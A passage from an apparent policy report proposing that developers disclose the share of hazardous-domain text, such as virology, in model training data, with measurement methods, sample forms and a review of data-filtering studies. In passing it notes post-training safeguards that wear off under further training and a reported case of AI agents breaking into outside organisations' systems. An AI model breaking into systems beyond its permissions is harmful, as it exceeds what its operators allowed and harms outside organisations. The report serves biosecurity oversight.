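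Nobody keeps an official register of the summaries, so these counts depend on how thoroughly someone searched. The lab found several only by chance, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The difficulty of finding summaries matters to anyone who wants to use them as a warning sign. Judging by their names, two models on the lab's lists are specialised in cybersecurity, where concentrated data could be a concern. Microsoft has published a summary for MAI Cyber 1 Flash, but the lab could not find one for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

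### What the largest developers disclose about science

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of the large companies' filings. OpenAI ticks the top size band for every modality. It lists the types of text as web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and "other text". Further down, it mentions "scientific and technical content" among its smaller public datasets and "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" among the websites it crawled. The form requires the names of those websites, but OpenAI gives only categories. Readers learn that the data included scientific text, which is true of practically every large language model.

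In the entry on synthetic data, OpenAI says it uses specialised models to write extra training data for domains where such data is "comparatively scarce". OpenAI does not name these domains in the summary, so virology could be one of them, or OpenAI might have avoided it on purpose.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers at least eight models in the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google says its text comes from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and uses nearly the same phrase in three other fields, including the one for naming large public datasets. It is a little more specific about its private datasets, which it says cover educational materials, "scientific reasoning" and mathematics. None of the other three companies gives this much detail about the subjects of its private data.

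Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Muse Spark, does not name any subject areas. Its descriptions of text, images and video, audio, and private datasets all use the same sentence about public data, third-party data and information from Meta's products. Meta also measures its audio and images in tokens, although the form calls for hours and numbers of images, so readers cannot compare those sizes with other developers' figures.

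Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions code, mathematics, reference sites and text from printed works that Anthropic acquired. It says Anthropic crawled addresses ending in .com, .org and .net, but doesn't list the websites by name.

| Developer and model | Large public datasets named | Closest the summary comes to biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | "Scientific and technical content" |
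| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Private datasets on "scientific reasoning" |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Nothing |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | Unnamed "specialized datasets" |

The two companies that name Common Crawl do not say which versions they used. The archive's operators update it regularly, so without the version a reader can't download the same pages and check them for virology. As of August, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab. Those names would be the best clue to whether a provider had scraped virology papers.

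Developers' descriptions of their filtering are just as unclear. OpenAI writes that it filtered its data for "quality and safety", and Google gives pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples of what its filters may remove. Developers can also filter out hazardous biology, which would lower a model's domain share. But a developer could truthfully write that it had filtered for safety whether or not it had removed dangerous virology papers.

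OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), from July, is almost identical in wording to the September summary for GPT-6 Astra. The main differences are the dates and the list of models that wrote synthetic data. The start of the crawling period moved from about 2018 in the first summary to March 2013 in the second, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI does not explain why. If OpenAI had doubled the share of virology in the training data between the two models, the descriptions could have stayed the same.

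The AI Accountability Lab assessed the earlier filing in *GPT-5.5* (2026) and gave OpenAI 67.6% for transparency but only 7.7% for the usefulness of the section on public datasets. It took off points mainly because OpenAI gave general answers where the form encourages detail.

The size bands do not help much either. Of the eleven models in the snapshot that Maynard used for comparisons, six were in the top band for text, five in the middle and none in the lowest. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. Training a model of SmolLM3's size on 10 trillion tokens, the bottom of that band, would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is around a thousandth of D's training compute, but D's developer would report the same band.

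### California's statements and the Stanford index

Developers have also begun publishing statements under California's Assembly Bill 2013. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls early compliance broad and vague, and gives OpenAI's statement as an example. According to Orr, OpenAI lists public internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users.

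That is less than OpenAI tells the EU. On a strict reading, the California law would also require the names of publishers. "Third-party licensed datasets" is a type of source, so a reader cannot tell whether the licensed data are newspaper archives or virology journals.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their models. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition also found training data to be among the most opaque areas, particularly how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. The large companies had not yet filed their EU summaries then, so a later edition may give them some credit for disclosing size bands and crawler names, but the summaries add little about subject matter.

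### Developers who name their data

The better summaries name the exact public datasets a developer used. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the public datasets section of Apertus's summary 100% for transparency and SmolLM3's 96%, while the lab later gave the same section of GPT-5.5's summary about 50%. Readers can download the named datasets and search them for virology. This is better than any percentage of virology text the developer could report, because readers do not have to trust the developer's definition of virology.

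Dataset names alone are not enough to calculate a domain's share of the training data, though. A developer might use all of one dataset and a tenth of another, or repeat a small dataset several times. The reader also needs to know how much of the training data came from each source, which some open projects publish too.

Suppose the developers of A and B both did so, and their mixtures happened to be the same. The figures in this table are invented. The developers would publish the first three columns, and a reader would not see the last two.

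| Source | Share of tokens | Tokens | Virology in A | Virology in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85% | 6.8 trillion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Source code | 9% | 720 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific papers | 4% | 320 billion | 2 billion | 78 billion |
| Mathematics | 2% | 160 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 8 trillion | 4 billion | 80 billion |

The published part is far more precise than anything in the EU summaries, and it puts an upper limit on virology papers. Papers supply 4% of the tokens, so virology papers cannot exceed 4%, or 320 billion tokens. But that limit is four times what B has and eighty times what A has. The row for scientific papers is the same for both, although virology makes up about 0.6% of A's papers and 24% of B's.

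The row for web pages is even less informative because it is so large. If 1% of those pages were about virology, they would add 68 billion domain tokens, almost as many as B has in total. A mixture table arranged by source works best when a developer has put the hazardous material in its own dataset. If C's developer had used a separate collection of virology papers, the table would list it at 4%.

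To measure how much of a training dataset covers a given subject, someone has to sort its text by subject. Any researcher can do this with public datasets, but only the developer can do it with private or licensed ones, unless it gives others access. Published data mixtures are therefore most complete for the projects that outsiders could already investigate.

### What the AI Office has asked for

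The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

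Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring their use. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

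The number of known summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. New model launches and the lab's continued searching contributed to the increase, and the requests may have too, but nobody has separated these effects.

Since then, the reported requests have been about other matters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report from October, describes questions to the two companies about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was still covering the Commission's questions to both companies about safety incidents.

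None of the reported questions were about which subjects the training data covered. But the copyright requests show that the AI Office can question more than 30 companies in one round. It could ask what percentage of their training data is about virology in the same way, if it could show that it needed the figure for its work. Mätzler also mentions that the Office has opened a whistleblower tool. The tool could matter more for training data than for most other topics, since few people outside a company can tell whether its data summary is accurate.

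### Contents without reasons

Orr argues that even more detailed summaries of what is in a dataset would reveal little about why it is there. Developers build datasets through a long series of improvised decisions, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. In Orr's view, this hides the points at which someone could have objected. For example, companies do not reveal how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Such a crawler might collect a lot of scientific text without anyone having decided that the model should know more science.

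Orr is concerned with bias, privacy and copyright, where the main dispute is often over why data was included. Those reasons matter less for a warning sign. If 80 billion tokens of virology make B dangerous, they do so whether its developer wanted a model with expertise in virology or just chose a crawler that collected heavily from university websites. A regulator can decide to test B based on the token count alone.

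A regulator has to know about the 80 billion tokens before it can ask why the developer included them. The reason then becomes more important, because a developer that added virology papers to build a tool for vaccine researchers probably knows what the model can do and may have planned safeguards, while one that added them by accident may not know and may have planned none.

Orr's argument also applies to the percentage itself. Calculating it requires deciding what counts as virology and how to treat a page that only mentions a virus, and a developer can make those decisions after seeing which ones give a lower number. A report of domain shares should therefore explain the method and why the developer chose it, even if the developer never has to justify the data.

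## How to define and measure a domain share

B's developer could honestly give three different figures for virology. If it had 20 billion tokens of virology text and trained on them four times, it could report 0.25% by counting each text once or 1% by counting every use. It might report 1.89% if it used the raw output of a fairly accurate sorting tool. A rule that requires a domain share therefore has to specify what to count, what belongs to the domain, and how to allow for the tool's mistakes.

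### What to count

Tokens are a better unit than documents for measuring a domain's share, because a model learns by predicting tokens. Documents are the easiest unit to use, since most sorting tools label a whole document at a time, but they vary in length. In one dataset described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), web pages were 23% of the documents but 50% of the tokens, while a collection of academic papers was 35% of the documents and 23% of the tokens. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which describes a Polish language model, already reports subject shares in tokens.

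Long documents that cover several subjects need a separate counting rule. For example, a 100,000-token medical textbook might have a 5,000-token chapter on virology. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, label each page by its most prominent topic, so under their rule the book would add nothing to virology. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk looks hazardous, so the book would add 100,000 tokens. Classifying each passage separately would add roughly the correct 5,000. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) picks out individual tokens, but passages of about 1,000 tokens are precise enough for a report.

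Since domain tokens include repeats, the developer has to add them up source by source:

domain tokens = unique domain tokens × number of times used, added up over all sources

The total number of training tokens has to count repeats in the same way as the domain's token count. Pinterest similarly counted views instead of posts when it measured how much rule-breaking content its users see, because one post may have thousands of views and another none (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). But a model may learn less from its fourth pass over a paper than from its first, so a report should also give the number of unique tokens.

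The developer also has to measure the data it trained on, after cleaning and selection. In the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, science and technology made up 4.1% of the tokens. Selecting pages with a popular filter that favours educational text raised the share to 15.8%, and another popular filter raised it to 8.4%. A share measured on the raw web pages could therefore be two to four times too low.

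Training also has several stages, and a single total can hide a stage that concentrates on one domain. If someone retrains A on another 76 billion tokens of virology, the overall share is 0.99%, but the share in the second stage is 100%. A reader learns much more about what the modifier was doing from the second figure. Each stage should therefore have its own line, including fine-tuning and reasoning training. The simplest rule is to count every token the model processed in training, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Synthetic text about virology then counts as virology, and the developer can state separately how much of it a machine wrote.

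### Drawing the category

Wettig and colleagues drafted a list of topics for web pages, starting from existing web directories. They had a large language model sort sample pages by topic. They then reviewed its answers and revised the topic definitions where its confidence was low. The final list has 24 topics, such as Religion, Travel, and Sports & Fitness. Running the large model on 200 billion tokens would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter model to copy its labels. On pages the large model labeled with fairly high confidence, the small model's labels matched 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% for the topic with the lowest agreement.

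None of the 24 topics is a hazardous domain. Biology is part of Science & Technology, along with physics, engineering and mathematics, and medicine is part of Health, so virology would end up in both. The researchers merged small subjects so that every topic would hold a reasonable amount of text, but this makes the list nearly useless as a warning sign. If 4.1% of A's data were in Science & Technology, B's extra virology would raise the figure to about 5%, a much smaller change than an ordinary quality filter makes.

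*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, sorts 24 trillion tokens into finer categories, using a system modelled on library catalogues. The categories have three levels, such as science, then mathematics, then algebra. They can isolate small subjects such as mathematics, which makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. A page can have a second label, which helps with text about both medicine and biology. However, library categories follow academic fields, which often don't match hazards. Even a virology label would group vaccine trials and plant viruses with research on making influenza spread more easily.

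A broad category is easier to measure. *Polish ModernBERT* merged its detailed labels into eight groups because its classifier was only approximate. But a trigger based on a broad category would flag the wrong models. A biology trigger, for example, would flag models that identify garden plants or advise farmers on crop disease, and a regulator who investigated a few dozen of these would soon start ignoring the flags.

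WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, gives a narrower definition. Its biology questions cover six areas, including reverse genetics and "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Its makers also define the boundary by example, using a set of 24,453 hazardous papers and a set of 66,360 general biology papers. Researchers have to register for access to the hazardous set, as O'Brien and colleagues explain. WMDP's makers kept their keyword list private and did not say which paper led to which question.

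They had good reason to be careful, since someone who wants to cause harm could use a precise list of hazardous topics to decide what to read. A developer could also use the list to collect training data. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a tool that takes one topic, uses a language model to break it into increasingly narrow subtopics, and then crawls the web for pages on each. Anyone with an official hazard list could use its topics as starting points.

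Anthropic ran into the same problem when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for nuclear weapons content. The agency had to keep some of its information classified, so Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts and ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the scores were right. A regulator could likewise publish a broad definition, such as virology, and keep the narrow one confidential. It could give developers a trained classifier instead of a list, but it would have to protect the classifier too, because anyone who obtained it could use it to find hazardous text.

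### Choosing a sorting tool

The tool that takes the least compute is a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 terms from hazardous papers, then flagged the 8.42% of their pretraining documents that contained at least two. In tests, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Many of the terms are ordinary biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

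A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a kind of text. Passing the flagged documents to a classifier and keeping only those it scored above 0.5 reduced the flagged share of the same pretraining data from 8.42% to 0.94%. The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the data for a later training stage, the two steps together flagged 2.02% of documents at a cut-off of 0.5 and 4.96% at 0.0105.

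They preferred the low cut-off because they wanted to remove hazardous text and accepted losing some harmless text. A developer that filters its data this way will have a flag rate ready to report, but that rate is a poor estimate of the domain share.

The most expensive option is to have a large language model judge each text against a written definition. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model with written instructions scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed texts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on examples scored 0.94. But the test documents were machine-written, and adding the large model to the filter for real training data made the results worse. The researchers suspect that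 the real documents differed too much from the test documents.

A developer can estimate a domain's share by labelling a random sample of the training data, which takes far less computation than labelling all of it. Labelling all of *Essential-Web v1.0* with a small model took about 90,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate B's 8 trillion tokens would take about 30,000. With perfect labels, a sample of 100,000 passages would give B's share to within about 0.06 percentage points and A's to within 0.014. The sample has to reflect training, so a text that the model saw four times should be four times as likely to be drawn. Wrong labels are a larger problem, and sampling does not fix them.

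### How small errors swamp small shares

Suppose a tool catches 90% of virology text, which is its detection rate, and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, which is its false-positive rate. It would give these results:

| Model | True share | Virology flagged | Other text flagged | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.045% | 1.00% | 1.04% |
| B | 1% | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1.89% |
| C | 4% | 3.60% | 0.96% | 4.56% |

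B's true virology share is twenty times A's, but its measured share is less than twice A's. About 96% of what the tool flags in A's data is harmless, because A has so much harmless text. The tool wrongly flags 1% of nearly 8 trillion harmless tokens, or about 80 billion, which is as much as all of B's virology text.

A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic and perhaps optimistic. *PETRA* (2026), a project to build training data for petroleum engineering, used a classifier that picks out text about energy. It misclassified 1.61% of a test set that was half energy text and half other text. Most of the mistakes were false positives, so its false-positive rate was between about 1.6% and 3.2%. Even a far better tool would struggle with A, because when the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong, as Dobi and colleagues point out.

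Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, gives the standard correction. The measured share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

measured share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

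true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For B, the corrected share is (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 1%. For A, it is (1.0445% − 1%) ÷ 89%, which is 0.05%. Dobi and colleagues suggest using the correction once the false-positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured share, and it is well above that for A, B and C.

### When the correction fails

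The correction is exact here only because the example gives the exact error rates. Suppose the developers assume a false-positive rate of 1% but the real rate is 1.1%. A's corrected share would then be 0.16%, about three times the true share. If the real rate were 0.9%, A's corrected share would be −0.06%, which is impossible. The same errors would change B's corrected share only to 1.11% or 0.89%.

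Medical surveys also often produce estimates below zero, according to *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020). Some researchers replace these with zero, but a developer that did this would be reporting that its data contained no virology when it had failed to measure the amount. Reporting a range is more honest, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for one that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. By that formula, A's developer would need to test its tool on roughly 190,000 passages known to be harmless to rule out a true share of zero, while B's developer would need about 500.

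A Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recounts that the survey team first estimated its false-positive rate from 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. Those 371 samples were too few to rule out that nearly all the positive results in the survey were false. The team later collected more results, for a total of 3,324 known negatives.

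Error rates from one set of texts may also be wrong for another. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, call the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction. The keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* is an extreme example. The published test results imply that it wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in one test set, which included general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. Yet it flagged only 8.42% of documents in the pretraining data. With the test's false-positive rate, the formula gives a domain share of about −209%.

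The same problem could make a harmless model look dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool wrongly flags 8% of ordinary biology text and 0.2% of everything else. If 10% of a model's data is biology, the tool wrongly flags about 1% of the total. Suppose a company then trains a model for farmers on 30% biology, with the same 0.05% of virology as A. The tool would flag almost 2.6% of its data. If the company corrected for false flags using the usual 1% rate, it would report a virology share of about 1.8%, more than B's.

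One solution is to measure the false-positive rate separately for each kind of source and correct each source's estimate before adding them up. *From Alarms to Probabilities* does this for a system that detects machine faults from vibrations, because its reviewers make more mistakes on some groups of recordings than on others.

The correction also becomes unstable as the detection rate approaches the false-positive rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a tool flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) documents such a case, in which an AI judge missed every fault in a batch of conversations.

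For a rare subject, the developer can avoid the false-positive rate altogether by having experts read everything that the tool flags in a sample:

true share = passages confirmed by experts ÷ (detection rate × passages sampled)

In 100,000 passages from A's data, the tool would flag about 1,040, and the experts would confirm about 45 as virology. Dividing 45 by 90% of 100,000 gives 0.05%, with a margin of about 0.015 percentage points. At a minute per passage, the reading would take two or three working days. If 45 hits are too few, the developer can use a method from Dobi and colleagues, who sample more heavily from items that an inexpensive model scores as risky and then adjust the weights to compensate. At Pinterest, this made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

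This method still depends on the detection rate, and the tool may miss whole kinds of virology text, such as papers in Chinese or lecture transcripts. But a mistake in that rate matters less. If the tool caught 80% of virology text instead of the assumed 90%, the developers of A and B would both report shares about a ninth too low, and B's share would still be twenty times A's.

### Share or absolute amount

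A and C both have 4 billion domain tokens, but C's share is eighty times A's because C has so little other data. D has the same share as A but five times as many domain tokens. Ranking the models by share puts C first, then B, with A and D tied for last. Ranking them by domain tokens puts B first, then D, with A and C tied for last.

The share shows specialisation well. A developer that gives 4% of a model's training to virology has probably done so on purpose, or at least chose sources where virology is common. But a developer can lower the share by dilution, which means adding harmless data. If B's developer added 72 trillion tokens of novels and news, B's share would fall from 1% to 0.1%, even though the model would still have trained on all 80 billion tokens of virology.

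Dilution costs money because the model has to train on the extra text. B's training compute would rise tenfold, raising its cost from about $270,000 to $2.7 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. Dilution is much cheaper for a small model. C's developer could bring C's share down to A's by training on 8 trillion tokens in total, which would raise the cost from under $1,000 to about $67,000.

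The share can also rise without any new hazardous data. If A's developer removed half of its text as spam but kept all the virology, the share would double to 0.1% while the number of virology tokens stayed at 4 billion. A rule based only on the share would penalise the developer for cleaning its data.

Domain tokens don't have either of these problems, but they tend to be high for any very large model. D has 20 billion only because its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens in total. A report should therefore give the domain share, the domain tokens and the total number of tokens. A regulator can then calculate domain compute, which is the share multiplied by total training compute.

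### A sample form

This form has eight lines for each domain. The entries for B assume that its developer used 20 billion unique tokens four times, did no training after pretraining, and had experts check the flagged passages.

| Line | Entry for B |
|---|---|
| 1. Domain and definition | Virology, regulator's public definition, version 1 |
| 2. Training stage and total tokens | Pretraining, 8 trillion |
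| 3. Domain tokens, counting repeats | 80 billion (range 74–86 billion) |
| 4. Unique domain tokens | 20 billion, used four times |
| 5. Domain share | 1% (range 0.93–1.07%) |
| 6. Machine-written domain tokens | None |
| 7. Sorting tool and detection rate | Trained classifier; caught 450 of 500 known virology passages |
| 8. Sample and expert check | 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens; 1,890 flagged, 900 confirmed |

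A reader can recalculate the share from lines 7 and 8 as 900 ÷ (0.9 × 100,000), or 1%. With the same tool and sample size, A's developer would report about 1,040 flagged passages, 45 of them confirmed, and a share between 0.035% and 0.065%.

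## How well a domain share predicts dangerous capability

Among models of the same size, the domain share is a fairly good guide to which ones contain the most knowledge of a hazardous subject. In several experiments, removing hazardous text from the training data lowered a model's score on tests of that subject, even when its size and training compute stayed the same. Across different sizes the share is a poor guide, because a large model can learn facts from a share at which a small model would learn almost nothing. The share is most useful for biological sequences, less useful for text about biology and chemistry, and close to useless for cybersecurity.

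A regulator who relies on domain shares assumes that models trained on a lot of hazardous data are dangerous and that models trained on little are safe. If high-share models often turn out to be harmless, the regulator wastes time on false alarms. Missing dangerous models with low shares is worse, because nobody goes on to test them. Hazardous text also makes a model dangerous only if the model gains hazardous knowledge from it and that knowledge is enough to help someone do harm. Most of the evidence covers only the step from text to knowledge.

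### Models trained with and without hazardous text

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to comparing A with B. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final stage used 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and most of the rest academic papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers.

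One model was trained on all of this data. For the others, the researchers removed documents that looked hazardous, using either their keyword list alone or the list followed by a classifier. The list alone removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage and 9% in the final stage. The researchers used a little of the remaining text twice for the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. By the rule of thumb, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so no compute threshold could distinguish between them.

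The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which are multiple-choice with four options. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the others.

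| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
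| List and classifier | Keyword list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points and the filtered models by 9 to 12. When the models scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge scores fell by less than two points.

The keyword list also removed a lot of harmless biology, which could explain part of the drop. But for the model in the third row, the researchers replaced the documents removed from the final stage with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the amount of science stayed about the same. That model still lost half of its lead over guessing. The text whose removal caused this loss was probably a small part of the data, since the list and classifier together flagged under 1% of the main stage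 at the stricter cut-off.

The same experiment suggests why a regulator might want to know about the training data as well as the test score. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model a safeguard after training that disrupts how it processes hazardous questions. The model then scored about as low as the filtered models, but the safeguard quickly wore off under further training, even on unrelated text. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the unrelated text, and they resisted learning the subject far better than the safeguarded models when trained on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. A low test score can therefore mean that a model never learned the subject or that a safeguard is suppressing what it learned, and knowing the training data helps a regulator tell which.

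Anthropic's filtering study found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, with and without text that their classifier flagged as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% reduction they report is relative to random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

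By the same measure, the multiple-choice reductions in *Deep Ignorance* are between 35% and 50%. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. Filtering did not significantly lower its scores on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized and has not published what share of the data the filter removed, so nobody outside the company can use the result to work out how much a given share matters.

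In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data had more effect on larger models than on smaller ones. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material, because models this small are too weak to show dangerous skills. When they removed individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The figure was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Judging a model by its compute can therefore greatly overstate what it knows about a subject that is missing from its data.

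They also found that small labelling errors made filtering much less effective, which suggests that a model learns a lot from a little leftover text. If so, going from no virology to A's 0.05% could matter more than going from 0.05% to 0.1%.

All of these experiments compare an ordinary amount of hazardous text with a reduced amount. None raised the share far above normal, as B's developer did, so they only indirectly support the claim that B knows more than A. WMDP also tests only factual knowledge, so it cannot show whether a model could help someone carry out the practical work.

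### How the amount needed depends on model size

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents, and further tests indicated that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

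Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that what a model learns depends on more than how many times the information appears in its training data, so a regulator cannot simply count domain tokens. They created biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They mixed these into ordinary web text at different shares and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person.

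A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, got less than 1% right when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy rose to 7% at a share of 30%, 40% at a share of 40%, and 58% at a share of 45%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then jumped to 80% at a share of 40%. Gu and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model learned almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

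Their explanation is that a model has limited room to store information, and training fills it with whatever lowers the average loss most. Storing a rare fact lowers the loss only when that fact comes up, so a small model's room is better used for general patterns of language. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns, so storing a rare fact can lower the average loss as much as storing another pattern.

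The argument gives a formula. The loss on web text falls with model size roughly as a power law, where c, k and α are constants:

loss = c + k × size^(−α)

The benefit of a little more room is the slope of this curve, which shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ size^(1 + α). A fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to beat that benefit, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact follows the same rule:

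threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ size^(1 + α)

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss curve, and their experiments gave 1.152. They also tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a proxy for how often each fact appears in training data. Larger models again learned rarer facts, and the relationship roughly followed a power law, although the exponent differed between families.

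The shares in the biography experiments don't carry over to the four imagined models. A has more than 100 times as many parameters as the 70-million-parameter model, and virology text is nothing like a list of biographies. But the exponents allow a rough comparison. If all four developers used the same kind of virology text, the frequency of any one fact in training would be proportional to the domain share. A model's reach, meaning how much rarer a virology fact it could learn than A could, would then be:

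reach = (share ÷ A's share) × (parameters ÷ A's parameters)^(1.152 to 1.283)

| Model | Share relative to A | Parameters relative to A | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 0.25 | 14–16 |
| D | 1 | 100 | 200–370 |

Suppose the rarest fact A can learn appears once in every million tokens of virology. B could learn one that appears once in 20 million tokens, and D one that appears once in 200 million or more. A's fact would appear 4,000 times during training, and D's at most 100 times.

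D therefore ranks well above B, although it has the same share as A and only a quarter of B's domain tokens. A trigger that flagged every share above 0.5% would catch B and C but miss D. The share correctly ranks A and B, which are the same size.

These figures are only a guide to how the models rank. The largest model in the experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so the estimate for D is a long extrapolation. The formula also assumes that each model trained long enough for the way it uses its capacity to stabilize. C trained on only 100 billion tokens, so its reach is probably lower than the figure in the table.

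Real virology text also covers facts that vary widely in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues accept that the sudden jump may be less visible in such mixed data, but they argue that each fact still has its own threshold. So a model probably learns more virology facts as the share rises, rather than suddenly mastering the subject at a single share.

How many more facts a model learns from a larger share depends on how quickly facts become rare. Suppose the second most common fact appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Twenty times the share would then make twenty times as many facts common enough to learn, until the text had no more facts to offer. Beyond that point, a larger share would add nothing, and B and D could know much the same virology. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of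 work on rare facts, warns that common evaluation practices obscure how models perform on them. A regulator who tests D with well-known facts could therefore underestimate what D knows.

Repetition within the domain also matters. When the share was too low for the 410-million-parameter model to learn the full set of biographies, Gu and colleagues removed almost half of them and repeated the rest more often, which raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%. A narrow collection used many times can teach a model more than a broad one with the same share, which is a good reason to keep the report's line for unique domain tokens.

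### Dangerous knowledge in models with a low share

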